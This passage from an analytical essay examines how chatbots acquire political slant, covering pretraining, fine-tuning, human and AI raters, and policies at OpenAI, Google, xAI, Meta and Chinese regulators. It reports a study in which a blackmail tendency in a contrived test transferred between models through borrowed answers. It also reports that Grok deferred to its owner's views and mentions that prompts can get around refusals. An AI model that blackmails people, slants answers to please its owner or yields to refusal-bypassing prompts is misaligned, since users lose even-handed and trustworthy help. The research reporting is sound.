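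The study does not measure party politics, but it comes closest with a second scheme, which sorts words by moral foundations. Psychologists who use this scheme usually find that liberals stress care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and sanctity. For positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Each group therefore combined liberal and conservative emphases, and neither was plainly to the left of the other.

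The comparison also shows only how base models differ, so a left-wing lean that Llama and Gemma shared from similar web text would not show up. The experiment does establish that identical choices by raters can produce different reward models. Only a small part of ordinary preference data touches on politics, so overriding a political lean might take far more than 100,000 pairs. That would fit Fulay and colleagues' finding that reward models trained only on factual statements still leaned left.

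### What models learn from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning can change a model's positions quickly. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on either WildChat's conversations with GPT-3.5 or Alpaca's model-written instructions and answers.

For the smallest Llama model, training on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca raised neutrality by only one point but raised support for immigration by 15. The other models and topics showed the same contrast. It matches the training data, in which 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's supported the topic.

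Alpaca's examples may teach a model to be agreeable rather than left-wing, because they support the topic whatever it is. The model's slant would then depend on how researchers phrase their questions. In America, supporting immigration is a left-wing position, but supporting the death penalty, another of the study's subjects, is a right-wing one. OpenAI models wrote the answers in both datasets, so the contrast must come from the prompts or from differences between the models, not from a political slant shared by all the company's models.

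*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal 2026 report from Google DeepMind, provides a rare look at this stage in a commercial system. Researchers gave pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. They then compared these with the released models on ethical dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers, cheating on programming tasks and a sample of 50,000 user prompts. The two sets of models behaved much alike. The researchers had not expected this and warn that it may not hold for other companies' models.

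The experiment didn't measure political slant. If political positions behave like these safety traits, Gemini's positions would come mostly from pretraining and example answers, and later ratings would add little. The experiment can't show how much pretraining and example answers each contribute.

Pretraining seems to matter more than fine-tuning for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement rather than political or cultural slants. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped fine-tuning data between OLMo and T5 base models and found that models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Bhatia and colleagues found large differences between datasets, but they measured positions that the example answers stated openly. A few thousand examples may change a stated view on immigration more easily than a habit of reasoning.

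A slant that appears in a chatbot before its own raters start work could still come from an earlier chatbot's raters. GPT-3.5, for example, was trained on human ratings before it wrote the answers in WildChat. If its raters or their guidelines rewarded neutral replies, a model fine-tuned on WildChat would pick up that preference without being trained on their ratings.

### AI raters

Much preference data now comes from AI raters, and any slant in these models also predates the ratings. An AI rater receives the prompt, the candidate answers and criteria for judging them, such as a list of qualities or a written principle. It picks the better answer or scores each one, and the developer trains on the result as if a person had chosen.

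An AI rater removes the disagreement found in a human panel. If 65% of people prefer the left-leaning answer about immigration, the best-fitting reward gap under the Bradley–Terry formula is about 0.62. If a single AI rater slightly prefers the left-leaning answer every time and reports only its choice, that answer wins 100% of the comparisons. The formula then has no finite best fit, and the reward gap keeps growing as long as training continues. A slight but consistent lean in one model can therefore have more effect than a clear majority among people. Recording the AI rater's confidence instead of its choice would reduce the problem.

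It is less clear how far AI raters lean. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had four models from OpenAI and Meta judge whether 200 statements from Austrian party manifestos were positive, negative or neutral about immigration. A typical statement said that the party stood for "a modern and objective immigration policy". The models judged each statement with and without a party's name attached.

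Adding the Greens' name made a model 13.9 percentage points more likely to call the same words positive. Adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made it 17.2 points more likely to call them negative. Human coders in an earlier experiment had also reacted to these two parties, but only the models reacted to the centre-left and centre-right parties too. When the researchers analysed both experiments the same way, the Greens' name had about twice as much effect on the models as on the people (46 points against 22).

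The names moved the judgements in both directions, so this isn't a left-wing bias. A party's record is also a reasonable clue to what a vague sentence means. The danger for preference data is that an AI rater might judge an answer by which side it sounds like rather than by its content.

In Khetan and Khetan's role-play test, the AI judges placed a balanced answer 15.5 points to the liberal side. They gave a clearly left-leaning sample answer 50.1 on average and a clearly right-leaning one −62.3. If the balanced answer really was balanced, the judges' idea of the centre was somewhat to its right, and using them to reward neutrality would push a chatbot slightly towards conservative answers. Khetan and Khetan may equally have written a balanced answer that leaned a little to the left. In either case, an AI rater's bias can differ in direction from the bias in its own answers.

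AI raters may also reflect some people's judgements better than others'. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, had GPT-4o and Claude rate how offensive or polite thousands of texts were, and compared the results with ratings from people whose age, gender and race were known. Telling the models to answer as a particular kind of person noticeably changed their ratings. The paper also cites earlier research in which most models' judgements were closer to those of White participants than to those of Asian or Black participants. The paper didn't cover politics, and all of these studies had models rate single texts, so they don't show whether an AI rater's bias would change which of two answers it prefers.

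### How a slant could spread between companies

If developers train their models on other companies' chatbots, or use those chatbots as raters, their models can unintentionally pick up a slant. Rozado suggested this in 2024 as a possible reason why chatbots from so many organisations leaned the same way. ChatGPT was the first to become popular, it leaned left, and other developers used its answers as training data. But Rozado acknowledged that it would be surprising if all 24 chatbots had used enough of ChatGPT's output to determine their politics.

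Developers have since copied from a wider range of models. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, a follow-up to the Gemini report, notes that the original answers to a set of OLMo 3's fine-tuning prompts came from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. OLMo 3, built by an American research institute, thus learned partly from Chinese models. If such copying is common, it would help explain why the left-leaning chatbots in the role-play test included models from both countries.

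The same report shows that a trait can pass between models in this way. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on 10,000 of OLMo 3's prompts, each time with answers from a different "teacher" model. The model trained on a larger Gemini model's answers tended to doubt that the year was really 2026, but the one trained on OLMo 3's original answers did not. A tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test followed the same pattern. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, hardly depended on the teacher.

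Only 734 of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo 3's eliminated the doubts about the year, but removing the prompts did not, apparently because the other answers carried enough of the trait. If political slant spreads in the same way, a company's chatbot could still acquire another chatbot's leaning from borrowed answers after the company had removed every political question. The company would do better to keep the questions and write new answers. However, the researchers didn't test a political trait, and a mistaken belief about the date may spread more easily than a view on taxation.

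Chatbots can also differ despite their shared sources. In the test on disputes between countries, all three Western developers' models moved against China after pretraining, while Alibaba's moved strongly in China's favour. On at least some subjects, what a company does with its own model affects the model's slant more than what it shares with its rivals.

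## Company rules and deliberate choices

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China only after pretraining, so something the company did to the model later must have made the difference. It could have been a political instruction, or just a batch of example answers that nobody had checked for politics. People who say that a company biased its chatbot on purpose can mean any of four things:

- a partisan aim: the company wants answers that help one political side;
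- a side effect: the company adopts a rule for another purpose, such as preventing harassment, although it could foresee that the rule would favour one side;
- tolerance: the company knows about a slant and leaves it in place;
- a correction: the company changes the model to bring it closer to a chosen standard, such as giving both sides equal space.

A partisan aim and a correction can look the same from outside, because in both cases the company chooses a change for its political direction. For example, a company might tell its raters to mark down answers that lecture users about racism. If it also tells them to mark down lectures about patriotism, it is probably correcting towards a standard. If all its examples of bad answers come from one side, its claim to be neutral is weak evidence. It is harder to show that a company tolerated a slant, because that takes evidence both that it knew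 about the slant and that it could have removed it without making something else worse.

### OpenAI's rules for its reviewers

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and right-wing outlets soon accused it of liberal bias. OpenAI replied in February 2023 with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, which included part of its guidelines for raters, whom it called "reviewers". The guidelines told them not to favour any political group, and OpenAI called any bias that still emerged a bug, not a feature.

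The Verge's *As conservatives criticize 'woke AI,' here are ChatGPT's rules* reprints OpenAI's advice on "culture war" topics. OpenAI wanted the chatbot to describe the viewpoints of people and movements, and to break loaded questions into simpler factual ones. It was not supposed to side with a party or judge a group as good or bad. If a user asked it to argue for a position, it should normally do so. OpenAI's example was an argument for using more fossil fuels, which the chatbot should provide "without qualifiers".

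One complaint against ChatGPT was that it had refused this very request. Perhaps the raters had ignored the rule, or the model had learned to refuse from other kinds of prompt. OpenAI may also have added the fossil-fuel example after the launch. Kopytoff (2023), in *'I can't answer that'*, reports that the guidelines date from July 2022 but that the company updated them in December, after ChatGPT was released. If it added the example then, it was correcting a fault that users had found. In all three cases, the written rule contradicted what the chatbot did, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI used the guidelines to pursue a partisan aim.

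The rest of the guidelines could still have had a political side effect. OpenAI told reviewers that ChatGPT should not produce harassment, or content that promotes hate based on a protected characteristic. It had an obvious commercial reason, since Microsoft had to shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it began posting racial slurs. USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) presents OpenAI's caution as an attempt to avoid a repeat. But Sap and colleagues found that conservatives tended to rate prejudiced posts about Black people as less offensive than liberals did. A rule against hateful content will therefore exclude more text that conservatives find acceptable than text that liberals do, at least on race. A critic named Denton told USA Today that OpenAI had "overcorrected" so far that ChatGPT would not engage with conservative issues.

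Another notorious answer was that using a racial slur is never morally permissible, even to disarm a nuclear bomb. This answer seems to apply a rule against slurs to a case the rule's writers never imagined.

On his podcast in March 2023, six days after the release of GPT-4, Lex Fridman asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the model's bias could be separated from that of the company's employees. Altman said he was most nervous about the bias of "the human feedback raters". He said choosing them was the part of the process that OpenAI understood least well, and that the company was still working out how to do it and how to verify that the sample was representative. He added that nobody would want all the labels to come from students at elite American universities.

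This is an unusually direct admission of a risk, but Altman did not say that the raters leaned left, and he could hardly have known without a way to check the sample. If OpenAI had then left the matter alone, that would be evidence that it tolerated a slant. In its February post, the company had promised to share aggregated demographic information about its reviewers. Two years later, Chalkidis found few details in any leading company's documents about how raters' backgrounds might influence the data. But OpenAI did keep revising its rules, so the early record best supports the view that the slant was a side effect of the guidelines. Raters' own politics may have added to it, a possibility that was acknowledged but not measured.

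### Google's image generator

In February 2024 Google's Gemini app drew historical figures with implausible ethnicities and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped the app from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

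Raghavan described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for a picture of football players probably don't want only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range made no sense, such as those with a particular historical setting. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. Raghavan said the company had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

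Google thus admitted that it deliberately chose diversity but denied wanting the results that caused the outcry. Those results were a foreseeable side effect, since a few test prompts about medieval kings would have exposed the problem. Critics answer that diversity is itself a political goal. The objection has some merit, because Google did decide what a footballer should look like when the user didn't specify. Still, a company with a partisan aim would gain little from pictures so wrong that it had to withdraw them within a month.

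Raghavan's account doesn't make clear whether the tuning changed the model's training or added words to users' requests. OpenAI seems to have added words to requests. Conitzer and Leben describe how, in December 2023, Leben got ChatGPT to print its standing instructions, which included a rule to "diversify depictions with people" when it passed requests to OpenAI's image generator. Such a rule doesn't involve raters' preferences, and a company can add or delete it in an afternoon. The Gemini affair is therefore good evidence of corporate priorities in 2024, but it provides very little evidence about preference data.

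### xAI's instructions to its tutors

Elon Musk's xAI, which calls its raters "tutors", made the clearest documented attempt to steer raters politically. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* (February 2025) draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees.

New tutors had to study a training document with ten principles for rating Grok's answers. Several would suit any company, including "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge". But xAI also told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and described wokeness as "a breeding ground for bias". Grok was not to bring up racism, Islamophobia or antisemitism, which xAI grouped as "social phobias", unless the user did. It was also to avoid activism on politics and climate.

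The worked examples are more revealing than the principles because they show tutors which answers to reward. xAI wanted "a hard yes" to the question of whether white people can suffer racism, and classed an answer about the effects of racism on marginalised groups as a violation. It also classed as a violation an answer saying that a diversity quota at Disney could help create meaningful representation. If asked whether misgendering people or nuclear war would do more harm, Grok was supposed to say that misgendering can be hurtful but the scale of harm is very different.

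The published examples all concern errors that conservatives complain about. They include no comparable warning to tutors about, say, nationalist sentiment, although the full document might. Still, few people of any party would object to the answer about nuclear war, which corrects an absurdity like ChatGPT's answer about the slur. The Disney example could also pass as a correction, because xAI complained that Grok had denied having opinions while stating one.

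xAI also influenced the choice of prompts. For a project on "political neutrality", which began in late 2024, it had tutors write questions that would challenge Grok on feminism, socialism and gender identity, and then adjust the answers. They were to train Grok out of using terms such as "LGBTQ+" when the user had not, and to encourage openness to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories. A company that collects preferences mainly on subjects where it expects left-wing errors will mostly get corrections to the right.

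Four of the workers felt that the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one called the result "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". The same worker thought xAI's training of new tutors was designed to filter out people with left-leaning views. If so, xAI would be selecting raters for their politics, but this is one person's impression. But another worker, with experience elsewhere in the industry, described the job as "very normal work". xAI did not respond to the article.

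The documents are evidence of a partisan aim, or at best of a correction that looked for errors on only one side. The company pursued it through guidelines, prompts and possibly the choice of raters. The documents don't show that it succeeded, and nobody has published a comparison of Grok before and after the tutors applied these rules.

### Changes to Grok's standing instructions

xAI also writes a system prompt for Grok, and changes to it take effect at once, without any retraining. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the February change in the table. The later ones come from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* and from *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*.

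| Date in 2025 | Change to the instructions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Grok must not name Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation | Users found the change; xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee |
| May | A warning about "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok repeated it in public; xAI said an employee had acted alone |
| 6 July | Assume that viewpoints from the media are biased; don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims that are well substantiated | Grok praised Hitler within days; xAI apologised and withdrew the second line |
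| 11 July | Don't blindly trust mainstream media | Grok dismissed the idea of many genders, which it had accepted on 8 July |
| 15 July | The "politically incorrect" line returns | |

Changes to Grok often followed complaints from Musk. In June 2025 a user objected to Grok's statement that right-wing political violence in America tends to be deadlier. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In another post, which Musk Watch quotes, he attacked its use of Media Matters and Rolling Stone as sources and told it, "You are being updated this week." When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would fix the answer by the morning. According to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

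The New York Times measured the effect by giving Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

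A Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) shows that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. These counts are less lopsided than the headlines suggested. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, tossing a coin for each answer would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. The division by subject and the reversals on questions Musk had complained about are better evidence that the instructions mattered.

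The Times also tested a version of Grok without the editorial instructions, which xAI sells to businesses. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison also suggests that xAI's tutors had too little influence to set Grok apart on these questions. By July 2025 they had been working under the anti-"woke" document for months, yet without the added instructions Grok still answered much like its rivals. The tutors may still have had some effect, since Grok might have been further left without them.

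Some of Grok's deference to Musk may have been an accidental by-product of training. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's views. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then looked for those of xAI or Musk to align itself with the company (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. It also said that following its developers' views was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

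The published instructions are also incomplete. xAI posts Grok's system prompts online, but Willison found that the published history was missing a line that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts. The line was about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".

### Grok's later versions

Grok has continued to change. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares conversations about abortion collected from Grok 3 in February 2026 and from Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question and to the first message pressing for a view. Grok 4.3 gave 34% of strongly liberal users a position in answer to the first question, and also answered conservatives more readily than Grok 3 had. According to the audit, outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended this change or whether it resulted from an unrelated training decision.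 Nobody can repeat the comparison, because xAI has withdrawn Grok 3.

A study by the research studio Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, released just before the November 2026 midterms, found a much stronger lean. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers asked two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%.

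The researchers repeated 30 of the races without web search. GPT-6.1 Sol still picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and refused in the other five. Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh infers that GPT's choice comes largely from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), while Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds. With search on, Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

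So Grok's Republican lean seems to arise mainly after training, although 30 races with three usable answers are little evidence of what Grok would choose without search. The cause of the searches is less clear. The researchers noticed that one request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (pieces of text) that they could neither see nor remove. These might be instructions about sources or technical directions with no political content. Without knowing what the tokens contain, the study can't establish whether xAI wanted the lean.

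OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and required a recommendation, whereas ChatGPT itself refuses to give one. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the refusals and that they produced similar choices.

### Meta's correction

Meta was more blunt than its rivals in acknowledging that its models had a political slant to remove. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and attributed this to the text available on the internet. It said it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue.

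Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on such topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. It also said that strongly slanted answers were about half as common as before, a rate comparable to Grok's. Meta did not explain in the announcement how it had made the change, which could have involved raters, new example answers or a different choice of prompts.

By Meta's own account, this is a correction, which implies that it had released earlier models with a slant it now called well known. It is unclear from this account how long Meta had known about the slant or whether it had tried to remove it. Meta attributes the slant to pretraining, an explanation that is convenient because it avoids blaming staff, but that also fits the evidence from open models. How well the correction worked depends on the test, since Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's comparison a few months later.

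### China's content rules

In China, the state sets the political aim for chatbots. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer chatbots to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also ban content that would undermine state power, the socialist system or national unity.

A technical standard of February 2024 applied this to training. Developers had to sample each source of training text and reject it if more than 5% of the sample was illegal or harmful, including political offences. They had to train and test their raters, and have a reviewer approve every safety-related label. The finished model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It also had to answer nearly all of another set on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company could not pass just by making its chatbot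 refuse to discuss politics.

The Chinese rules therefore cover raters, pretraining text and test prompts. A developer may follow them only to stay in business, but the resulting political slant is still deliberate, because the rules are meant to produce it. They are a natural explanation for Qwen's shift in China's favour, whether it came through raters or example answers.

Company rules and deliberate choices don't explain the liberal answers that Chinese models give on American questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro generated an argument against the death penalty, which China still uses. The Chinese government controls its country's chatbots more closely than any American company controls its own, but it evidently hasn't removed every leaning that conflicts with its policies, perhaps because it never looked for this one.

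### The case that the slant is deliberate

Musk made the charge in December 2022, writing that training AI "to be woke—in other words, lie—is deadly" (quoted in The Daily Beast's *Why 'Woke' Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*). The fuller argument starts from the companies' rules on hate and diversity, which match the priorities of one side, and from their staff, who mostly work in a liberal city. Altman, asked whether employees affect a system's bias, answered "100%". Companies also change their products within days when a scandal threatens sales, as Google did. If a left-wing slant survives for years, the argument goes, the companies must want it or at least not mind.

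President Trump adopted much of this argument in an executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. One of its examples is an unnamed model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The order attributes this to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy.

The order sets two conditions for the models federal agencies may buy. They must be "truth-seeking", which covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral. Under the second condition, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A developer that secretly added a conservative or liberal instruction would therefore break this condition, but one whose model picked up a slant from web text would not obviously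 do so.

The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to keep out and gives no example of a right-wing slant. Judged by the test applied to xAI's document, it illustrates its standard of neutrality with errors from one side only, though the neutrality rule would apply equally to Grok.

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write both conditions into contracts for language models. It also told them to ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and model cards, which describe how a model was built and tested. The order lets vendors show that they comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, and discourages agencies from demanding model weights. The order does not specifically mention preference data or raters' instructions, which would be the most useful records for finding out how a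 slant got in.

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, asking for records of their dealings with the Biden administration. The committee wanted to find out whether officials had pressed the companies to make AI systems suppress lawful speech. Scale AI, which had supplied raters to OpenAI, also received a letter, but xAI did not. Such records could reveal government pressure but would be less likely to show what a company had told its raters.

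### The companies' replies

OpenAI has consistently denied any partisan aim. In a Fox News article by Miller, the company said that detectable political bias is rare in ChatGPT's answers and is declining with newer models. According to the same article, xAI promotes Grok as the only platform that isn't "woke". Google admitted making a mistake but did not admit a political motive, and Meta blamed bias on the internet.

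The rater instructions now public are those OpenAI released and those leaked from xAI. OpenAI's instructions forbid taking sides. xAI's also require neutrality, but direct raters to watch for one side's errors. OpenAI's release proves little about what its staff said in their weekly meetings with reviewers, since no company would publish a partisan instruction. However, no public document supports the accusation that staff gave partisan instructions.

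A chatbot's left-wing slant is weak evidence that its company had a partisan aim. The chatbots of Gab and xAI also leaned left in the Washington Post test, even though both companies wanted the opposite.

The slant's persistence is a better argument. Westwood and colleagues reduced the perceived slant by simply instructing the chatbots to be neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a company can make a chatbot present both sides almost every time. OpenAI has known about the complaints since 2022 but was still selling a model in 2026 that leaned left under most scoring methods, so it is fair to say the company tolerated some slant.

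How much bias OpenAI tolerated depends on the standard used to judge it. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate objectivity, scored its models against a rubric based on them, and reported progress, as a company correcting bias would. But OpenAI chose the rubric, under which even its reference answers do not score zero, and it left web search out of the test. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* argues that OpenAI never defines "bias" and mainly measures whether ChatGPT sounds opinionated. A model could improve on such a test by adopting a more detached tone while still selecting its facts from one side.

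### What the companies' policies require now

OpenAI's political rules have moved from a list for reviewers towards general values. OpenAI said in the first *Model Spec* (2024) that it had based parts of the document on instructions it already used for RLHF. The defaults in *Introducing the Model Spec* included assuming an objective point of view, not trying to change anyone's mind, encouraging kindness and discouraging hate. On a subject such as transgender rights, a rater might have to choose between an answer that sets out both positions and one that leaves out a view many readers would find hateful. These short defaults don't settle which answer the rater should choose.

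In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec to let ChatGPT discuss more controversial subjects, in the name of "intellectual freedom", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. The company has since described its policy as objectivity by default, with users free to adjust the chatbot. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

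Anthropic went through a similar change. Its earlier constitution listed principles for AI raters, including one against choosing answers that are "toxic, racist, or sexist", according to *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*. That rule could have had the same side effect as OpenAI's rule on hate. In its January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train Claude, Anthropic instead explains its reasons at length. It wants Claude to handle politics rather like a judge or civil servant, who serves people of every party. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. Anthropic adds that this does not excuse false balance where the evidence is clear.

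Both policies describe a correction towards even-handedness, and neither contains a partisan aim. They are also harder to audit than the 2023 rules. Anyone could check whether ChatGPT wrote the argument for fossil fuels without qualifiers, but it takes judgement to decide whether an answer treats a question as contested or as settled by the evidence. The political biases of the people and AI raters who make that judgement during training may affect it.

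## Evidence that would separate the explanations

Questioning a chatbot cannot show how much of its political lean came from the starting model and how much from the raters. Under the ideal formula for preference optimisation, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a chatbot that takes the pro-immigration side in 70% of its answers could have got there in many ways. For example, the starting model may already have taken that side 70% of the time, with raters evenly split. The starting model may instead have been evenly split, with raters choosing the pro-immigration answer 52.1% of the time. Or it may have taken that side only 30% of the time, with raters choosing it 54.2% of the time.

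Questioning the chatbot wouldn't reveal why the company hired the raters behind that 52.1% either, so finding that raters caused a slant wouldn't show whether the company wanted it.

The explanations do make different predictions about other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Raters and prompts | Pretraining text and example answers | Deliberate decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stages | Slant appears or grows during preference optimisation | Slant is there before preference optimisation | Slant appears at whichever stage the company altered |
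| Topics | Strongest where raters compared opposing positions | Follows the balance of the text, topic by topic | Strongest on subjects the company's rules single out |
| Companies | Models differ where raters differ | Models with similar text or borrowed answers resemble each other | Differences follow the companies' aims |
| Changed raters | Slant moves towards the new raters' views | Little change | Changes only if the company was acting through its raters |
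| Changed prompts | Slant changes on the affected subjects | Little change | Changes only if the company was acting through its prompts |
| Internal documents | Raters chosen for cost or skill, with their politics unchecked | Slant measured before any ratings | Political direction given as a reason |

A deliberate decision by the company could produce almost any pattern in the first five rows, because a company can act through the text, the example answers, the prompts or the raters. This explanation is therefore hard to refute, but most results also lend it little support. Experiments on training can show where a slant enters, but finding out why it is there requires evidence about the company's conduct.

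### Changing four things at once

The most informative experiment would vary several possible causes together. Researchers would recruit a mostly liberal and a mostly conservative panel of raters, prepare one set of ordinary requests and another with many political questions, write two sets of guidelines, and pick two base models. Training a separate model on each combination would give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 models, which would all answer the same test questions.

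In this factorial design, every model contributes to every comparison. The main effect of the raters is the average slant of the eight models trained on the liberal panel's choices minus that of the other eight. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. The invented figures below show the share of left-leaning answers, and each cell is an average across four models.

| | Ordinary prompts | Political prompts |
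|---|---|---|
| Mostly liberal raters | 60% | 75% |
| Mostly conservative raters | 58% | 45% |

Changing the panel of raters moves the models by two points with ordinary prompts and by 30 with political ones, so the raters' main effect of 16 points describes neither case. The choice of prompts determines how much the raters' politics affect the model, but its main effect is only one point, and a researcher who looked at that alone would conclude that prompts hardly matter. A result like this is plausible because the value gap in ordinary preference data is so small.

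If changing the panel of raters made almost no difference even with political prompts, that would be strong evidence against the explanation that raters cause the bias. If the panels and guidelines shifted the models' answers much more than the choice of base model did, pretraining would look less important. If the guidelines had no effect, that would suggest that a company couldn't have used them to steer its model, though it might have steered it another way.

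The experiment's weak point is its base models. If two of them had learned the same left lean from similar web text, they would score alike, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that pretraining doesn't matter. Ideally, researchers would pretrain one model twice on text with different political balances, but *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* calls this "costly and unrealistic". The example answers also need to be the same for all 16 models. Varying them as a fifth factor would be better still, since they seem to set many of a model's positions, but this would double the number of models to 32.

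Results can also vary by chance between repeated runs of the same training. If the standard deviation between runs were four points, the standard error would be two points for a main effect and four for the 28-point interaction in the table. Training each combination three times would reduce these to about 1.2 and 2.3.

A university could run this experiment with open base models, and a large AI company already has the models, suppliers and money. If the candidate answers come from a fixed pool, the researchers can train both base models on the same ratings, so they need eight sets of ratings. Raters can't forget guidelines they have read, so each set of guidelines needs its own liberal and conservative panels. At a dollar per comparison, the low end of Lambert's estimate, eight sets of 10,000 comparisons would cost $80,000 before computing costs.

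*Planted in Pretraining* used a smaller version of this design to study cognitive biases, with two base models, two sets of example answers and three runs of each combination. It deliberately used models whose biases ran in opposite directions. On one test of whether beliefs interfere with logic, fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50. A political version should also use models that lean in opposite directions, because comparing two models that start out alike would show little about where their slant comes from.

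The experiments by Ali et al. and Törnberg et al. compared raters with different politics, but neither both used real raters and measured political slant.

### Reweighting choices people have already made

A cheaper test uses existing preference data. Suppose liberals make up 60% of the raters and choose the left-leaning answer 75% of the time, while conservatives make up 40% and choose it 40% of the time. The pooled rate is:

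$$0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.40 = 0.61$$

To imitate an even panel, an analyst gives each liberal's choice a weight of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and each conservative's a weight of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The rate becomes:

$$0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.575$$

In the raw data, raters chose the left-leaning answer 11 points more often than an even split, and the make-up of the panel accounts for 3.5 of those points. The other 7.5 would remain with a balanced panel, because liberals chose the left-leaning answer by a wider margin than conservatives rejected it. The margins may differ because the left-leaning answers were better written, or because many conservatives agree with liberals on the subjects covered.

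The next step is to train one model on the raw data and one on the reweighted data, and to compare the reward models as well as the chatbots. Finding the same slant in both chatbots would not rule out an effect of the panel's make-up, because preference optimisation magnifies the slant and can hide a real difference. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a neutral starting model, the ideal chatbot gives the left-leaning answer 98.9% of the time with the raw data and 95.4% with the reweighted data, even though the gap between the two answers' rewards falls by a third, from 0.45 to 0.30.

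Reweighting also works only if the conservatives in the data resemble those who are missing. If one rater in 20 is conservative, raising their share to half means counting each conservative's choices ten times, including any that are unusual among conservatives. Conservatives who do online rating work may also be younger or better educated than most. Conservatives and other raters must also have judged the same prompts and answers, or the calculation will confuse differences in opinion with differences in subject matter. Reweighting can't show how raters would have judged answers that none of them saw.

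The data must include each rater's politics, which rules out the public versions of most company datasets. Community Alignment is a better candidate because it includes political views and many of its raters judged the same answers. But its raters come from five countries, so "left" and "right" won't mean the same thing for all of them.

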